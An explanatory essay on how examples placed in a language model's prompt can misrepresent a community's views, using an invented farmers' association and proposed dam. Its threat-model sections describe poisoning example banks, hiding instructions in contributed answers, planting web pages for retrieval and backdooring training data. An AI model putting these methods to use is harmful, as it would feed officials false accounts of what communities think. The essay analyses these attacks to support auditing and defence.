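# How examples given to a language model can misrepresent a community's views

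## How a model infers a group's views from a few examples

A language model can answer questions on behalf of a group of people. The operator, meaning the person or body that runs the system and writes its instructions, shows the model a few things that members have said and asks what the group would say about something new. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, list current uses such as testing a survey before launching it, simulating how people behave, and checking how well a model represents a nation or a demographic group. The model produces a portrayal, which may be a chosen answer, a set of percentages or a written statement that the system reports as the group's view. Not having to ask the group itself saves money and time, but if the examples give a wrong picture of the group, the portrayal will probably be wrong too, and there will be no new answers from the group to contradict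 it.

A language model is a program that predicts, one small piece at a time, what text is likely to follow its input. During training, its developer adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, until the predictions are good. The weights usually stay fixed after that, so anything specific to a request has to be in the input, or prompt, including the instructions, any background documents and the question.

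In-context learning is a model's adaptation to examples in its input, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the standard account. Until then, developers mostly adapted a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. Brown and colleagues instead put as many examples in the input as GPT-3 could take in at once, typically 10 to 100, and had the model continue the pattern. For example, if the input lists a few English phrases with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English phrase, the model supplies the French. Textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) call this few-shot learning, as opposed to zero-shot, where the input contains no examples.

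A preference example pairs a question or situation with the answer, rating or opinion attributed to a group or its members.

### The farmers and the dam

Take an invented case. An association of 1,200 farmers faces a proposal for a dam. If someone asked every member, 30% (360 people) would support it, 55% (660) would oppose it and 15% (180) would be undecided. Nobody has asked. But the association has old surveys on other subjects, and a consultant puts some of the results into a language model's input. In the layout that Liu and colleagues used, the input would run in this order:

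1. An instruction: here is how members of this association answered some related questions; estimate how the same members would answer a new one.
2. Should the district charge more for irrigation water? Yes 20%, no 70%, undecided 10%.
3. Should the state be able to buy farmland for public works without the owner's consent? Yes 12%, no 80%, undecided 8%.
4. Would you accept a shorter watering season in return for a guaranteed supply? Yes 48%, no 37%, undecided 15%.
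5. A reminder that the new question concerns exactly the same group.
6. The dam question, with its three possible answers and no percentages.

Items 2 to 4 are the preference examples, and none of them mentions a dam. Hostility to compulsory purchase suggests opposition to a reservoir that floods fields, while the wish for a guaranteed supply suggests support. The model has to weigh these conflicting examples in a single pass over the text.

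Liu and colleagues used up to five example questions, choosing the five most similar to the new question where the survey allowed it. The consultant could also show individual people instead of group percentages. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a system in which each example pairs one respondent's demographic profile with that person's answer to the question being predicted. For each question from the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, the system uses the same 20 past respondents as examples for every person whose answer it predicts, so one bad example would affect every prediction for that question.

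A sentence or two from the operator can determine whether the model treats five survey results as evidence about the farmers or as examples of the answer format. In a second version of their prompt, Liu and colleagues filled the same five slots with answers from a random group, named the target group in the instruction, and told the model to use the examples only as a guide to formatting.

The form of the question can also change the answer. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares two ways of asking. One has the model answer as a single member of a demographic group twenty times and counts the results. The other asks once for the group's percentages. Liu and colleagues compared a model's stated percentages with the answer it would give if told to pick one. When the prompt named the group, the top answer differed on 37% of World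 Values Survey questions, averaged over three models. With the same examples, the consultant could get "most oppose" from one phrasing and "support" from the other.

### What the examples have to overcome

The model starts with a prior, meaning its assumptions about a group before it processes any examples. Here, those assumptions are whatever its training text implied about farmers, water and dams.

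One way to think about in-context learning treats it as Bayesian inference, in which each example shifts the odds between competing pictures of the group. (*Foundations of Large Language Models* mentions several rival interpretations, so this is a way to reason about the process and not an established mechanism.) Suppose there are only two kinds of farmers' association, those that mostly want water and those that mostly fear losing land, and that the model's prior favours the first by 3 to 1. Suppose also that an 80% vote against compulsory purchase is three times as likely from an association that fears losing land. The rule is

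$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of this example if they mostly want water}}{\text{chance of this example if they mostly fear losing land}}$$

One such example changes the odds from 3:1 to 1:1. A second, if it is independent of the first and equally strong evidence, changes them to 1:3. Together, the two examples lower the estimated probability of "wants water" from 75% to 25%, even if both are false.

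Real models follow this ideal loosely. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish between examples that draw out a skill the model already has, as in translation, and examples that must override its prior with new information, such as a particular group's preferences. They call a model's ability to adjust to such new information in-context steerability. They compared models after their first round of training with versions that had also gone through instruction tuning, which turns a model into a helpful assistant. On tasks that needed steering, the tuned versions' accuracy was significantly lower in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in 7. On ordinary tests of skill, it was higher in 8 of 24 and lower in 2. They guess that instruction tuning may leave models with very strong priors, or give them too much practice at questions with one right answer. The models had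 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to today's leading systems, although the distinction between the two uses of examples does.

### Training a module on other groups

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes an early attempt to get around this weakness. The researchers had tried putting a group's survey answers directly into the input of two small models of the time, Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B. With the answers included, the models matched the group's views significantly worse than they did with no information about the group. The researchers suspected that the layout of the answers was too unlike anything in the models' training text.

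So they left the language model alone and trained a separate, smaller module to do the inferring. It works like this. The language model first converts each pairing of a question with a possible answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text's meaning. To each embedding the system attaches the share of the group that chose that answer: "charge more for water: no" would carry 0.70 for the farmers. Training then runs over many groups whose answers are already on file. The system picks a group at random, splits its data into a part with the shares visible and a part with the shares hidden, and adjusts the module to predict the hidden part from the visible one. In symbols, the module's parameters $\theta$ should make this quantity as large as possible:

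$$\text{average over groups and splits of}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hidden}} \log p_\theta\bigl(s_i \mid \text{all embeddings, visible shares}\bigr)$$

Here $s_i$ is the true share for hidden item $i$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the module assigns to it. After enough training rounds, the module has learned which opinions tend to occur together, for instance whether groups that dislike compulsory purchase also tend to dislike large public works. For a new group, the operator supplies the few known answers and the module predicts the rest without further training. By design, the order of the examples does not affect the predictions.

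Zhao and colleagues tested the module on 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries, holding some groups back from training each time. With 15 example data points for one model and 20 for the other, the module's predictions scored 7.1% higher than the next best method on the US groups and 8.4% higher on the countries. For Nigeria, fewer than ten examples were enough to improve the match.

The farmers' portrayal now depends on both their own sample and the groups from which the module learned which opinions tend to go together. Those groups may not resemble a farmers' association. Zhao and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that biased or harmful preferences in either set of data may show up in the output.

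### Retrieving examples by agreement and strength of feeling

An operator with thousands of stored answers cannot show the model all of them and needs a rule for choosing. The stored answers are called the example bank, and automatically selecting from them for a given question is called retrieval. Retrieval usually selects the items whose text is most similar to the new question. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SPICA*, object that this ignores the group. Two groups that share a bank get the same items for the same question, however much their priorities differ.

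Each scenario in SPICA's bank contains a prompt that someone might send to a chatbot, several possible responses, and individual people's ratings of how appropriate each response is, from 1 to 5. The responses cover five styles: a polite refusal, a short factual answer, a detailed factual answer, a survey of different perspectives, and an outright opinion. Because the bank keeps individual ratings, not just averages, SPICA can calculate two further scores for each group.

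The first measures agreement within the group. Write $r_p(x',y')$ for person $p$'s rating of response $y'$ in stored scenario $x'$, and $\bar r(x',y')$ for the group's average rating of that response. With $N$ raters,

$$\text{stability}(x',y') = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\bigl(r_p(x',y')-\bar r(x',y')\bigr)^2$$

and the scenario's score, $g_{\text{stability}}(x')$, is the average over its responses. This is the variance with a minus sign in front, so the highest possible score is 0, when everyone gives the same rating.

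The other score measures strength of feeling. It asks how far apart one person's ratings of the different responses lie, and then averages over people. With $K$ responses, and $\bar r_p(x')$ for that person's own average rating,

$$\text{contrast}(x',p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y'}\bigl(r_p(x',y')-\bar r_p(x')\bigr)^2$$

and $g_{\text{contrast}}(x')$ is the average over raters. (The published formula uses the same symbol for both averages; the version here follows the description in words.) Someone who rates everything 3 scores zero.

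Four invented farmers rating two responses show how the scores come apart:

| Stored scenario | Ratings of response A | Ratings of response B | Agreement | Strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared strong view | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | −0.25 | 2.5 |
| Shared indifference | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep split | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 5, 5 | −4 | 4 |

The dam case looks much like the case in the bottom row. A rule that heavily weights agreement will tend to skip the questions that divide members, and whoever decides what goes into the bank could exploit this.

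SPICA combines the scores with the ordinary text distance $d(x,x')$ between the new prompt and the stored one:

$$\bar d(x,x') = w_d\, d(x,x') + w_s\, g_{\text{stability}}(x') + w_c\, g_{\text{contrast}}(x') + c$$

Chen and colleagues used linear regression to fit the weights separately for each group, so that the weighted total predicts how badly the group's ratings of the stored responses would mismatch its ratings of responses to the new prompt. A lower total is therefore better. For the non-religious groups, the fit sometimes implied that the scenarios closest in wording were less useful.

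To fill the bank and tune the weights, the researchers recruited 544 people in four US groups: Republicans and Democrats, each divided into those who regularly take part in religious activities and those who do not. These people had to cover 510 prompts, each with responses from two models, and every scenario had only two raters per group. "Agreement within the group" therefore meant agreement between two people, and one careless or dishonest rater would supply half of the group's evidence on a scenario.

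The new scores retrieved better-matched scenarios. The average mismatch in ratings fell from 1.60 to 1.42 with GPT-4o and to 1.44 with the much smaller Llama 3 8B. However, Chen and colleagues measured this on the data they had used to tune the weights, and the improvement did not surprise them.

In the more informative end-to-end test, 120 new people rated finished answers to prompts that hadn't been used in tuning. On GPT-4o, the best version of SPICA scored 0.072 points higher on the 5-point scale than the model's ordinary output. This version gives the model both a well-liked and a disliked response for each scenario. Choosing examples by similarity alone raised the score by 0.019 points. No method was significantly better across all four groups together, and on Llama 3 8B, SPICA's gain was 0.005 points.

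SPICA's largest gain over similarity-based retrieval was 0.16 points, for the two Republican groups on GPT-4o (p = 0.044 for the non-religious group and 0.051 for the religious one). Similarity-based examples had made the output slightly worse than the ordinary model's for both Republican groups and better for both Democratic groups. With SPICA, the output was slightly better than the ordinary model's for all four groups, but the Democratic groups gained less than they had from similarity alone. These effects are small and come from a small test, but they suggest that the same bank of examples can work well for one group and badly for another, depending on how the system picks from it.

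### One perspective or the whole spread

What counts as a faithful portrayal of the farmers depends on the job. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, drew the distinction that most later work uses. Steerable pluralism means that a model can take on a specified perspective and answer consistently with it. Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a named population does. (They also define a third aim, presenting the full range of reasonable answers.)

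Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a question about car-free streets. A model steered to prioritize access for people with limited mobility should explain and follow that priority. A model meant to reflect the distribution of views should report something like 50% support for broad expansion, 30% for expansion with exemptions and 20% for leaving things as they are, if those are the real shares.

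A model steered towards the association's majority would argue against the dam, which fairly represents 660 members. If the consultant presents this as what the farmers think, the 360 supporters and 180 undecided members are left out, even if every example is accurate. A distributional portrayal would give all three shares, with 30% in favour, 55% against and 15% undecided. Existing systems perform different tasks. Group Preference Optimization predicts shares of this kind, SPICA steers a chatbot towards responses that a group finds appropriate, and others write a consensus statement from members' contributions.

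Both aims have known weaknesses. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering to a broadly defined group can flatten its members into a stereotype, and that matching a distribution requires someone to specify whose views it covers, such as those of all 1,200 members or only those who came to the last meeting. Even a model that matches the overall distribution can misrepresent subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large subgroups, one 80% in favour of an option and the other 20%. A model that swaps these figures gets both subgroups wrong but still reports the correct overall figure of 50%.

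### Why builders use examples, and who controls the result

The appeal of giving examples in a prompt is mostly practical. Fine-tuning takes computing power and access to the model's weights, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out, whereas a prompt works with almost any model. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) treats in-context learning as the option for cases where data are scarce. Zhao and colleagues ran two of their comparison methods on only one of 15 survey topics, because separate training for about a thousand individuals was impractical. In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), Adams, Hu and colleagues retrieve five examples for each question when the model is used, so an operator can change the target values without retraining.

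Each of these conveniences also helps someone who wants to change the portrayal. Since the weights stay the same, inspecting or testing the model on its own will not reveal a distortion in the input. Since there are few examples, each one has a large influence. In a set of five, one false entry is a fifth of the model's evidence. Changing the examples takes no technical skill, because a contributor, meaning anyone whose answers, ratings or texts can become preference examples, only has to fill in a form. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the AI company's current guide for its Claude models, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of output. It advises builders to vary them so that the model does not pick up unintended patterns, but someone with access to the example bank can add such patterns on purpose.

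The consultant could mislead the model without lying, by replacing the compulsory-purchase question with another old result, in which most members wanted more reliable water in dry years. Every example would still be true, but together they would describe an association that worries chiefly about water. The model could then reasonably infer that most members support the dam.

This control has limits. The *Spectrum Tuning* results suggest that a model with a strong prior may respond only weakly to its examples. False examples then do less damage, but true ones also help less, and the consultant gets the views of farmers in general instead of these 1,200.

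## Who could distort the portrayal, and in what ways

People other than the consultant could also change what the model reports about the farmers. A threat model describes an attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses these headings to classify attacks on AI. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that poisons the examples given to a group-preference system, so the evidence comes from attacks on related systems, mostly ones that answer factual questions or learn from poisoned training data.

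Distorting a portrayal is what NIST calls an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes the system produce output that suits them. NIST's other categories cover attempts to interrupt a service, extract private information or get round restrictions on use. A distortion may suit the attacker without completely reversing the community's view. If 55% of the farmers oppose the dam, moving six percentage points from "oppose" to "undecided" leaves 49% opposed, and the dam's sponsor can announce that most farmers do not oppose it.

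The attacker usually needs only what NIST calls resource control, the ability to alter documents that a model takes in while it is running. NIST's scale of attacker knowledge runs from complete knowledge of the system, including its weights, to almost none. In the farmers' case, an attacker would probably gain more from knowing which questions the consultant will ask and how retrieval works than from knowing the weights. Someone who knows that a question about the dam is coming can submit an entry that resembles it.

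### Four positions

The operator controls the instruction, the examples, the answer options and the published result, and can distort the portrayal without falsifying any of them. They can run ten defensible versions of the input and publish the one that favours the dam, which is far cheaper than repeating a real survey until it gives the desired result. Wu and Bodhwani point out that people easily confuse a responsive model with a faithful one. If the output changes when the operator adds a phrase describing the group, the model may be reflecting something true about the farmers, or it may be exaggerating an association with the phrase.

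A contributor controls only their own text. One farmer who lies in a survey of all 1,200 members shifts the totals by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if retrieval gives the model only five individual answers and the liar's is among them, the lie counts for far more. Contributors can also pose as several members, or word an answer so that the model treats it as an instruction. NIST explains that this second attack, called prompt injection, is possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) raises a similar worry that strategic inputs may change how citizens' digital stand-ins behave, and with that the collective result.

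*Training AI to be Loyal*, a white paper from Sentient Research (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), describes a dilemma in restricting who can contribute to community-run models. Any member should be able to suggest data, but the community also has to keep out malicious entries and fake identities.

An employee, a survey contractor or someone with a stolen password might be able to edit the example bank. They could add answers, or rewrite, relabel or delete other people's, and each change can affect every later question that draws on the bank. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that almost all the literature on poisoned training data deals with inserting or substituting text rather than deleting it. They also describe "clean label" attacks, in which every altered item still has the label that a human checker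 would give it. The nearest equivalent in a bank of opinions is the selective example, a true answer that misleads without the rest, as when the consultant left out the vote on compulsory purchase. An editor can make the remaining answers misleading in the same way by deleting entries.

An outsider cannot change the example bank, so they can distort the portrayal only if the system also retrieves web pages. *TRIS* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on question-answering systems, in which the attacker plants a few documents designed to rank highly for one question and the model then gives the attacker's answer instead of the true one. To work, a planted page has to reach the model's input and outweigh whatever else is there. That research concerns questions with a correct answer, and a page about farmers' opinions might influence the model more or less than the pages it describes. But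 if the association has hardly any web presence, a page reporting an invented poll may be the only thing the search finds about its views on the dam.

### Five kinds of distortion

On the farmers' case, where the true shares are 30% for, 55% against and 15% undecided, the distortions look like this:

- Inventing a position on a question never asked. The portrayal reports that 70% of members would accept market-price compensation for flooded land, although no survey ever mentioned compensation.
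- Reversing a majority. The portrayal reports 55% for the dam and 30% against.
- Exaggerating agreement. The portrayal reports 85% against, 10% for and 5% undecided. The majority is on the correct side, but the 540 members who do not oppose the dam have shrunk to 180.
- Erasing a minority. The 360 supporters disappear and the other 840 members become the whole association, 79% against and 21% undecided. A written statement can do this without any false figures, by giving only the reasons for opposing the dam.
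- Presenting one faction as the whole group. Suppose 200 members own large irrigated holdings, and 160 of them support the dam. "Farmers back the dam, with 80% in favour" is true of those 200 and false of the association.

These distortions can overlap. The large landowners' figure, for example, also reverses the majority. Even an honest estimate about the dam concerns a question that nobody has asked the members. It becomes an invented position when the operator presents it as something they said. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists presenting synthetic responses as genuine public opinion among the misuses of such systems.

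The evidence an auditor could find depends on what the attacker had to add or change. The table applies to cases where someone has saved every input, every change to the bank and a copy of every retrieved page. Its entries are deduced from each attacker's access, not drawn from known attacks.

| Distortion | Operator | Contributor | Editor of the example bank | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a position | A published figure with no survey question behind it | One person's text that claims to report what "members" think | A stored question that is missing from the original questionnaires | A retrieved page about a poll the association never held |
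| Reversing a majority | Several saved runs, with only the favourable one published | Many similar entries, or an instruction inside an answer | Shares that differ from the original survey results | A page whose figures contradict the association's records |
| Exaggerating agreement | An input without the "undecided" option | Near-identical answers from supposedly separate people | Lopsided results present, close ones missing | Several pages that repeat one claim from one source |
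| Erasing a minority | An answer option or a set of examples missing from the input | An instruction inside an answer to disregard other views | Fewer entries than the survey had respondents | Retrieved pages that crowd members' own answers out of the input |
| Presenting a faction as the whole | An instruction that names the association, with examples from one branch | A contributor list dominated by one branch | Entries relabelled from the branch to the association | A faction's website in place of the association's |

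Most traces of distortion are in the inputs and records, so someone who sees only the finished portrayal will miss them. The operator can remove traces most easily, because the operator usually keeps the records and can discard unfavourable runs. An editor's changes are easier to catch if someone else holds the original survey forms.

### Telling distortion from honest error

Each of these distortions can also happen unintentionally. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reviews studies in which models favoured dominant views and flattened the views of smaller countries and subgroups. The groups that models favour also vary arbitrarily by model and topic, so an auditor can't use a model's usual error on one topic to correct its results on another. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that models' survey answers change with the order and labelling of the options. An operator who lists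 "support" first out of habit would publish the same figure as one who does it after finding that it favours the result they want.

Ordinary design choices can have similar effects. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trains a model on a group's survey answers by pairing a reply that takes the group's most common position, marked as preferred, with a reply that takes any other position, marked as rejected. This is a reasonable way to study how a model adopts a group's stance, but if the consultant used it to portray the whole association, training would push the model away from the answers of 45% of members. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) makes a related criticism, that large studies of AI in public deliberation did not account for differences between subpopulations. It calls for research on how models' own biases might override minority perspectives.

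Some invented numbers show how little a wrong answer proves. Suppose that someone has tampered with 2% of portrayals, that tampering reverses the majority nine times in ten, and that honest systems get the majority wrong on one question in five. Then

$$P(\text{tampering} \mid \text{reversed majority}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.2} \approx 0.08$$

so about 92% of reversed majorities would be honest mistakes. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing the model's output with and without the group information against the same real data. If the farmers' actual answers are closer to the output without examples, then the examples made the portrayal worse, but a careless consultant and a dishonest one would both fail this test. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the bank's edit history, discarded runs, or errors that keep favouring the dam's sponsor over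 many questions.

### The groups most exposed

The farmers could settle the matter with a vote, but the groups that operators most want to simulate are often harder to ask. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) reports that researchers see particular value in sampling the opinions of hard-to-reach populations, although the evidence on accuracy is inconclusive. There may be no recent survey of such a group to check a false portrayal against. False examples might also influence the model more if its training text contained little about the group, but that is a guess.

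Small subgroups of a well-documented group have the same problem. Suppose 30 of the 1,200 farmers are tenants who would lose their livelihoods to the reservoir. A random survey of 100 members would let an auditor roughly check a claim about the whole association, but it would reach only two or three tenants, too few to check a claim about them.

Even large organisations may lack membership records. In Poland, around 1.3 million farmers nominally belong to KRIR, the national body for the agricultural chambers. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, quotes the country's Supreme Audit Office, which concluded in 2021 that the chambers did not know all the members they were supposed to represent. Without a membership list, nobody can draw a random sample or tell whether a contributor belongs to the group.

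### Who may speak for the farmers

If an association's board backs a dam and most members don't, an example bank built from the board's statements will misrepresent the members' views, even if every statement is recorded correctly. Copa-Cogeca, a powerful farming lobby in Brussels, claimed to represent all 22 million European farmers. Its secretary-general conceded in an interview that the real number was lower, but could not say what it was. Smaller-scale and younger farmers in particular told Lighthouse Reports that they did not feel represented. The journalists spoke to about 120 people, nearly half of them farmers. Because this was not a random sample, the interviews show that some farmers feel this way, but not how many.

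Salkin argues in *Speaking for Others* that a person becomes a group's spokesperson if an audience treats them as one, for instance by relying on their account of what the group wants. This can happen without the group's consent or the person's knowledge. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, gives the example of Booker T. Washington, who offered public concessions on behalf of Black Americans at an exposition in 1895. Nobody had elected him, but Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, had introduced him as a representative. Salkin writes about human spokespeople, but the argument seems to apply to a model's portrayal of a group too. Once an official treats the model's output as the farmers' position, it represents them, even if the consultant attached a disclaimer.

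Elected bodies have the clearest claim to speak for their members, who authorized them and can vote them out. But a board may be entitled to disagree with its members. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contrasts AI delegates, which reproduce how people would vote, with AI trustees, which act in people's best interests even where that departs from their immediate preferences. A board acting as a trustee might support the dam because it expects worse droughts. That may be good leadership, but the board's support would be poor evidence of what 1,200 people think.

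Random samples avoid this problem, at least at the start. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, objects to giving decision-making power to panels of citizens chosen by lot. A panel mirrors the public before it studies the issue, but afterwards its members are better informed and have often changed their minds, so they no longer represent what the public thinks. Citizens who disagree with the panel's majority also cannot hold it to account. These are strong objections to letting 100 farmers decide about the dam for everyone else, but they have much less force against asking the same 100 what they think before any discussion. Lafont accepts that ordinary polls can track public opinion more or less reliably.

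Relying on whoever turns up is easy but can misrepresent the community. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, used meeting minutes from 97 cities and towns around Boston to identify people who spoke about proposed housing. The speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, homeowners and longtime residents. Only 15% of them supported the new housing, whereas 56% of voters in the same places had backed a law promoting affordable housing in a 2010 referendum. The comparison is imperfect, because someone can support such a law and still oppose a building next door. But the gap is large, and it can arise without anyone lying. In the dam case, the farmers whose fields would flood have the strongest reason to attend a meeting.

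Of these options, asking a random sample of people before any discussion is the best way to collect preference examples. The board should still decide whether anyone may publish a portrayal in the association's name. Open submissions can bring up reasons and minority positions that a small sample would miss.

### Compared with retraining on false data

An attacker could instead try to put false views into the model's weights. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) assumes an attacker who can add documents making up as much as 0.1% of the original training text, but who knows nothing about the model's design or later use. In *PoisonForge* (2026), the attacker adds false examples that make up about 1% of a fine-tuning dataset, for instance 10 pairs of instructions and responses, and has no access to the finished system's instructions. Attacks on the input require access while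 the system is running, according to *Thought-Transfer* (2026). That would normally be a serious obstacle, but a group-preference system that invites contributions gives contributors some of that access.

The amount of text an attacker needs varies widely. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, of training text. Of that total, 0.1% is 11 billion tokens, although this is the attacker's upper limit and not necessarily the amount needed to succeed. Poisoning a fine-tuning dataset takes far less text, but it works only if a builder uses that dataset. In the farmers' prompt, one false survey result of about twenty words would be a third of the evidence.

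An attack on the examples is also much easier to undo than an attack on the training data. The operator can delete the false entry and run the question again, although a council may already have acted on the first answer. To remove the influence of training data exactly, a developer has to retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier saved version. NIST warns that backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, can survive further fine-tuning and safety training.

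It is less clear whether poisoned prompts or poisoned training data are easier to detect. An auditor can read five examples in a minute, while *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the volume of training data makes it impractical to check every sample. But many people may use a poisoned model, and any of them might notice something odd. A poisoned prompt may affect only one association, and if the operator doesn't save it, auditors can't inspect it.

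Some systems are open to both kinds of attack because they keep learning from the public. Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline in 2016, less than a day after launch, because users had poisoned it through their conversations. NIST links this and similar incidents to models that update continuously on new data. An example bank that accepts new entries every day has a similar weakness, but restoring last week's copy is much easier than retraining a model.

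## Measuring the error that occurs without an attack

Systems make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them, so an auditor looking for tampering first needs a baseline that measures how far the system's portrayals fall from real answers without interference. Suppose the consultant's system reports that 60% of the farmers support the dam, 25% oppose it and 15% are undecided, when the real shares are 30%, 55% and 15%. This error is unremarkable if the baseline shows that the system often misses by this much, but if the system usually comes within a few percentage points, the auditor should examine the examples closely.

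### Total variation distance

A common way to measure the gap is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It runs from 0, when the sets are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap. If $p_i$ is the real share for option $i$ and $q_i$ is the portrayed share,

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

and for the dam,

$$\frac{1}{2}\bigl(|0.30-0.60| + |0.55-0.25| + |0.15-0.15|\bigr) = 0.30$$

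Halving the sum corrects for counting every misplaced member twice, once under the option that is too small and once under the one that is too large. The result means that 30% of the association, or 360 farmers, would have to change their answers to make the portrayal true.

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) preferred this measure to Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, because the divergence becomes infinite if a portrayal gives 0% to an option that even one person chose. A portrayal that left out the undecided farmers would get the worst possible score, however accurate the rest of it was.

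### Different portrayals at the same distance

Total variation distance doesn't measure the direction of an error. The table compares the consultant's portrayal with several other distortions and with a system that gives every option an equal share.

| Portrayal | Support | Oppose | Undecided | Total variation distance | Distance that counts answer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant's portrayal | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
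| Majority reversed | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Agreement exaggerated | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Supporters erased | 0% | 79% | 21% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Opponents shown as undecided | 30% | 25% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Opposition trimmed to below half | 30% | 49% | 21% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Four different portrayals all score 0.30. One helps the dam's sponsor, another helps its opponents, and a third removes 360 supporters from the record. An auditor should therefore keep the shares themselves and note the direction of each error.

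The last column uses Wasserstein distance. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses it for survey questions because total variation ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that predicts "a fair amount" gets the same total variation score as one that predicts "not at all". Wasserstein distance measures how many steps along the scale people would have to move, on average, to turn one set of shares into the other. Dividing by the longest possible move puts the result between 0 and 1. If "undecided" is halfway between support and opposition, misreporting opponents as undecided counts half as much as misreporting them as supporters. Reporting both distances is easy.

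A low score doesn't show that a system has captured farmers' views. The equal-shares row uses no information about farmers, yet it is closer to the truth than every other portrayal in the table except the trimmed one. Liu and colleagues found a real case of this when they ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched the percentages one open model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, produced when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second because its people's answers were spread almost evenly over the options. A low score also doesn't guarantee that the model has the most popular answer right.

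A score for one question also doesn't measure how members' answers to different questions are related. Of the 1,200 farmers, 55% oppose the dam and 70% oppose a higher charge for irrigation water, so anywhere from 300 to 660 could oppose both. A portrayal could have a distance of 0 on each question and still be wrong about whether the association contains one large bloc of opponents or two partly separate ones.

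### How close models came in 2024

Meister and colleagues measured error without an attack in a setting close to the consultant's. They asked five models of the time to estimate how groups such as Democrats, women or the population of a country would answer three sets of questions: contentious questions from US surveys, questions from international surveys, and a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books.

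One version of the prompt contained only the group's name. Another also included the group's real answers to five similar questions. To choose these, the researchers found the ten questions closest in wording and kept the five whose answers differed most, so that a model couldn't copy the shares from a near-duplicate.

They also compared three ways of asking for a distribution:

- reading off the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and so on as its next piece of text
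- having the model write a string of 30 letters, as if 30 members of the group had answered
- asking the model to state the percentages

Error was lowest when models stated percentages. Anthropic's Opus had the lowest average error, 0.226, over all three sets of questions and both kinds of prompt, and GPT-4 was just behind at 0.229. Giving every option an equal share scored 0.363. With strings of letters, the best result was 0.278, but part of that error is chance, since even 30 draws from the true distribution were 0.115 away from it on average. Raw next-letter probabilities scored between 0.455 and 0.550, worse than equal shares.

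A small experiment with a biased coin suggests that this last failure isn't simply due to missing information. The researchers gave a model the coin's chance of landing heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its next-letter probabilities were far from the number in the prompt, but its stated percentages and its strings of flips were much closer. An auditor who reads raw probabilities from a chat model may therefore greatly underestimate how much information the model has about a group.

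The five real examples usually reduced the error, but by very different amounts. On the US survey questions, they cut Opus's error from 0.238 to 0.146, but GPT-4's only from 0.181 to 0.179. On the international questions, they cut Opus's error from 0.275 to 0.208.

The results for books were much less impressive. The best score with examples was 0.207, barely better than the 0.223 for equal shares. For Opus, adding the group's name raised the error from 0.210 to 0.285. Given only a party label, the models on average portrayed 25% of Democrats as "very likely" to read a given book, when the real figure was 12%. An error of about 0.22 means little without the equal-shares score for the same questions, because it can be respectable on one set of questions but about the same as equal shares on another.

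Meister and colleagues also paid people to make the same estimates for the US survey and book questions. Their average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. The researchers didn't find this encouraging, because people are known to be poor at guessing the views of the other political party, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses. They declined to set a maximum error for safe use, since that depends on the purpose.

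### What the 2026 studies add

The largest recent test covers communities much smaller than a country or a political party. Lin and Wei (2026) built *CommunityBench*, a set of 12,149 items from 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit, and ran 17 models on it. A typical item has a post and about four comments. The model is given a profile of the community and has to pick the comment that its members preferred, or estimate how approval was divided among the comments.

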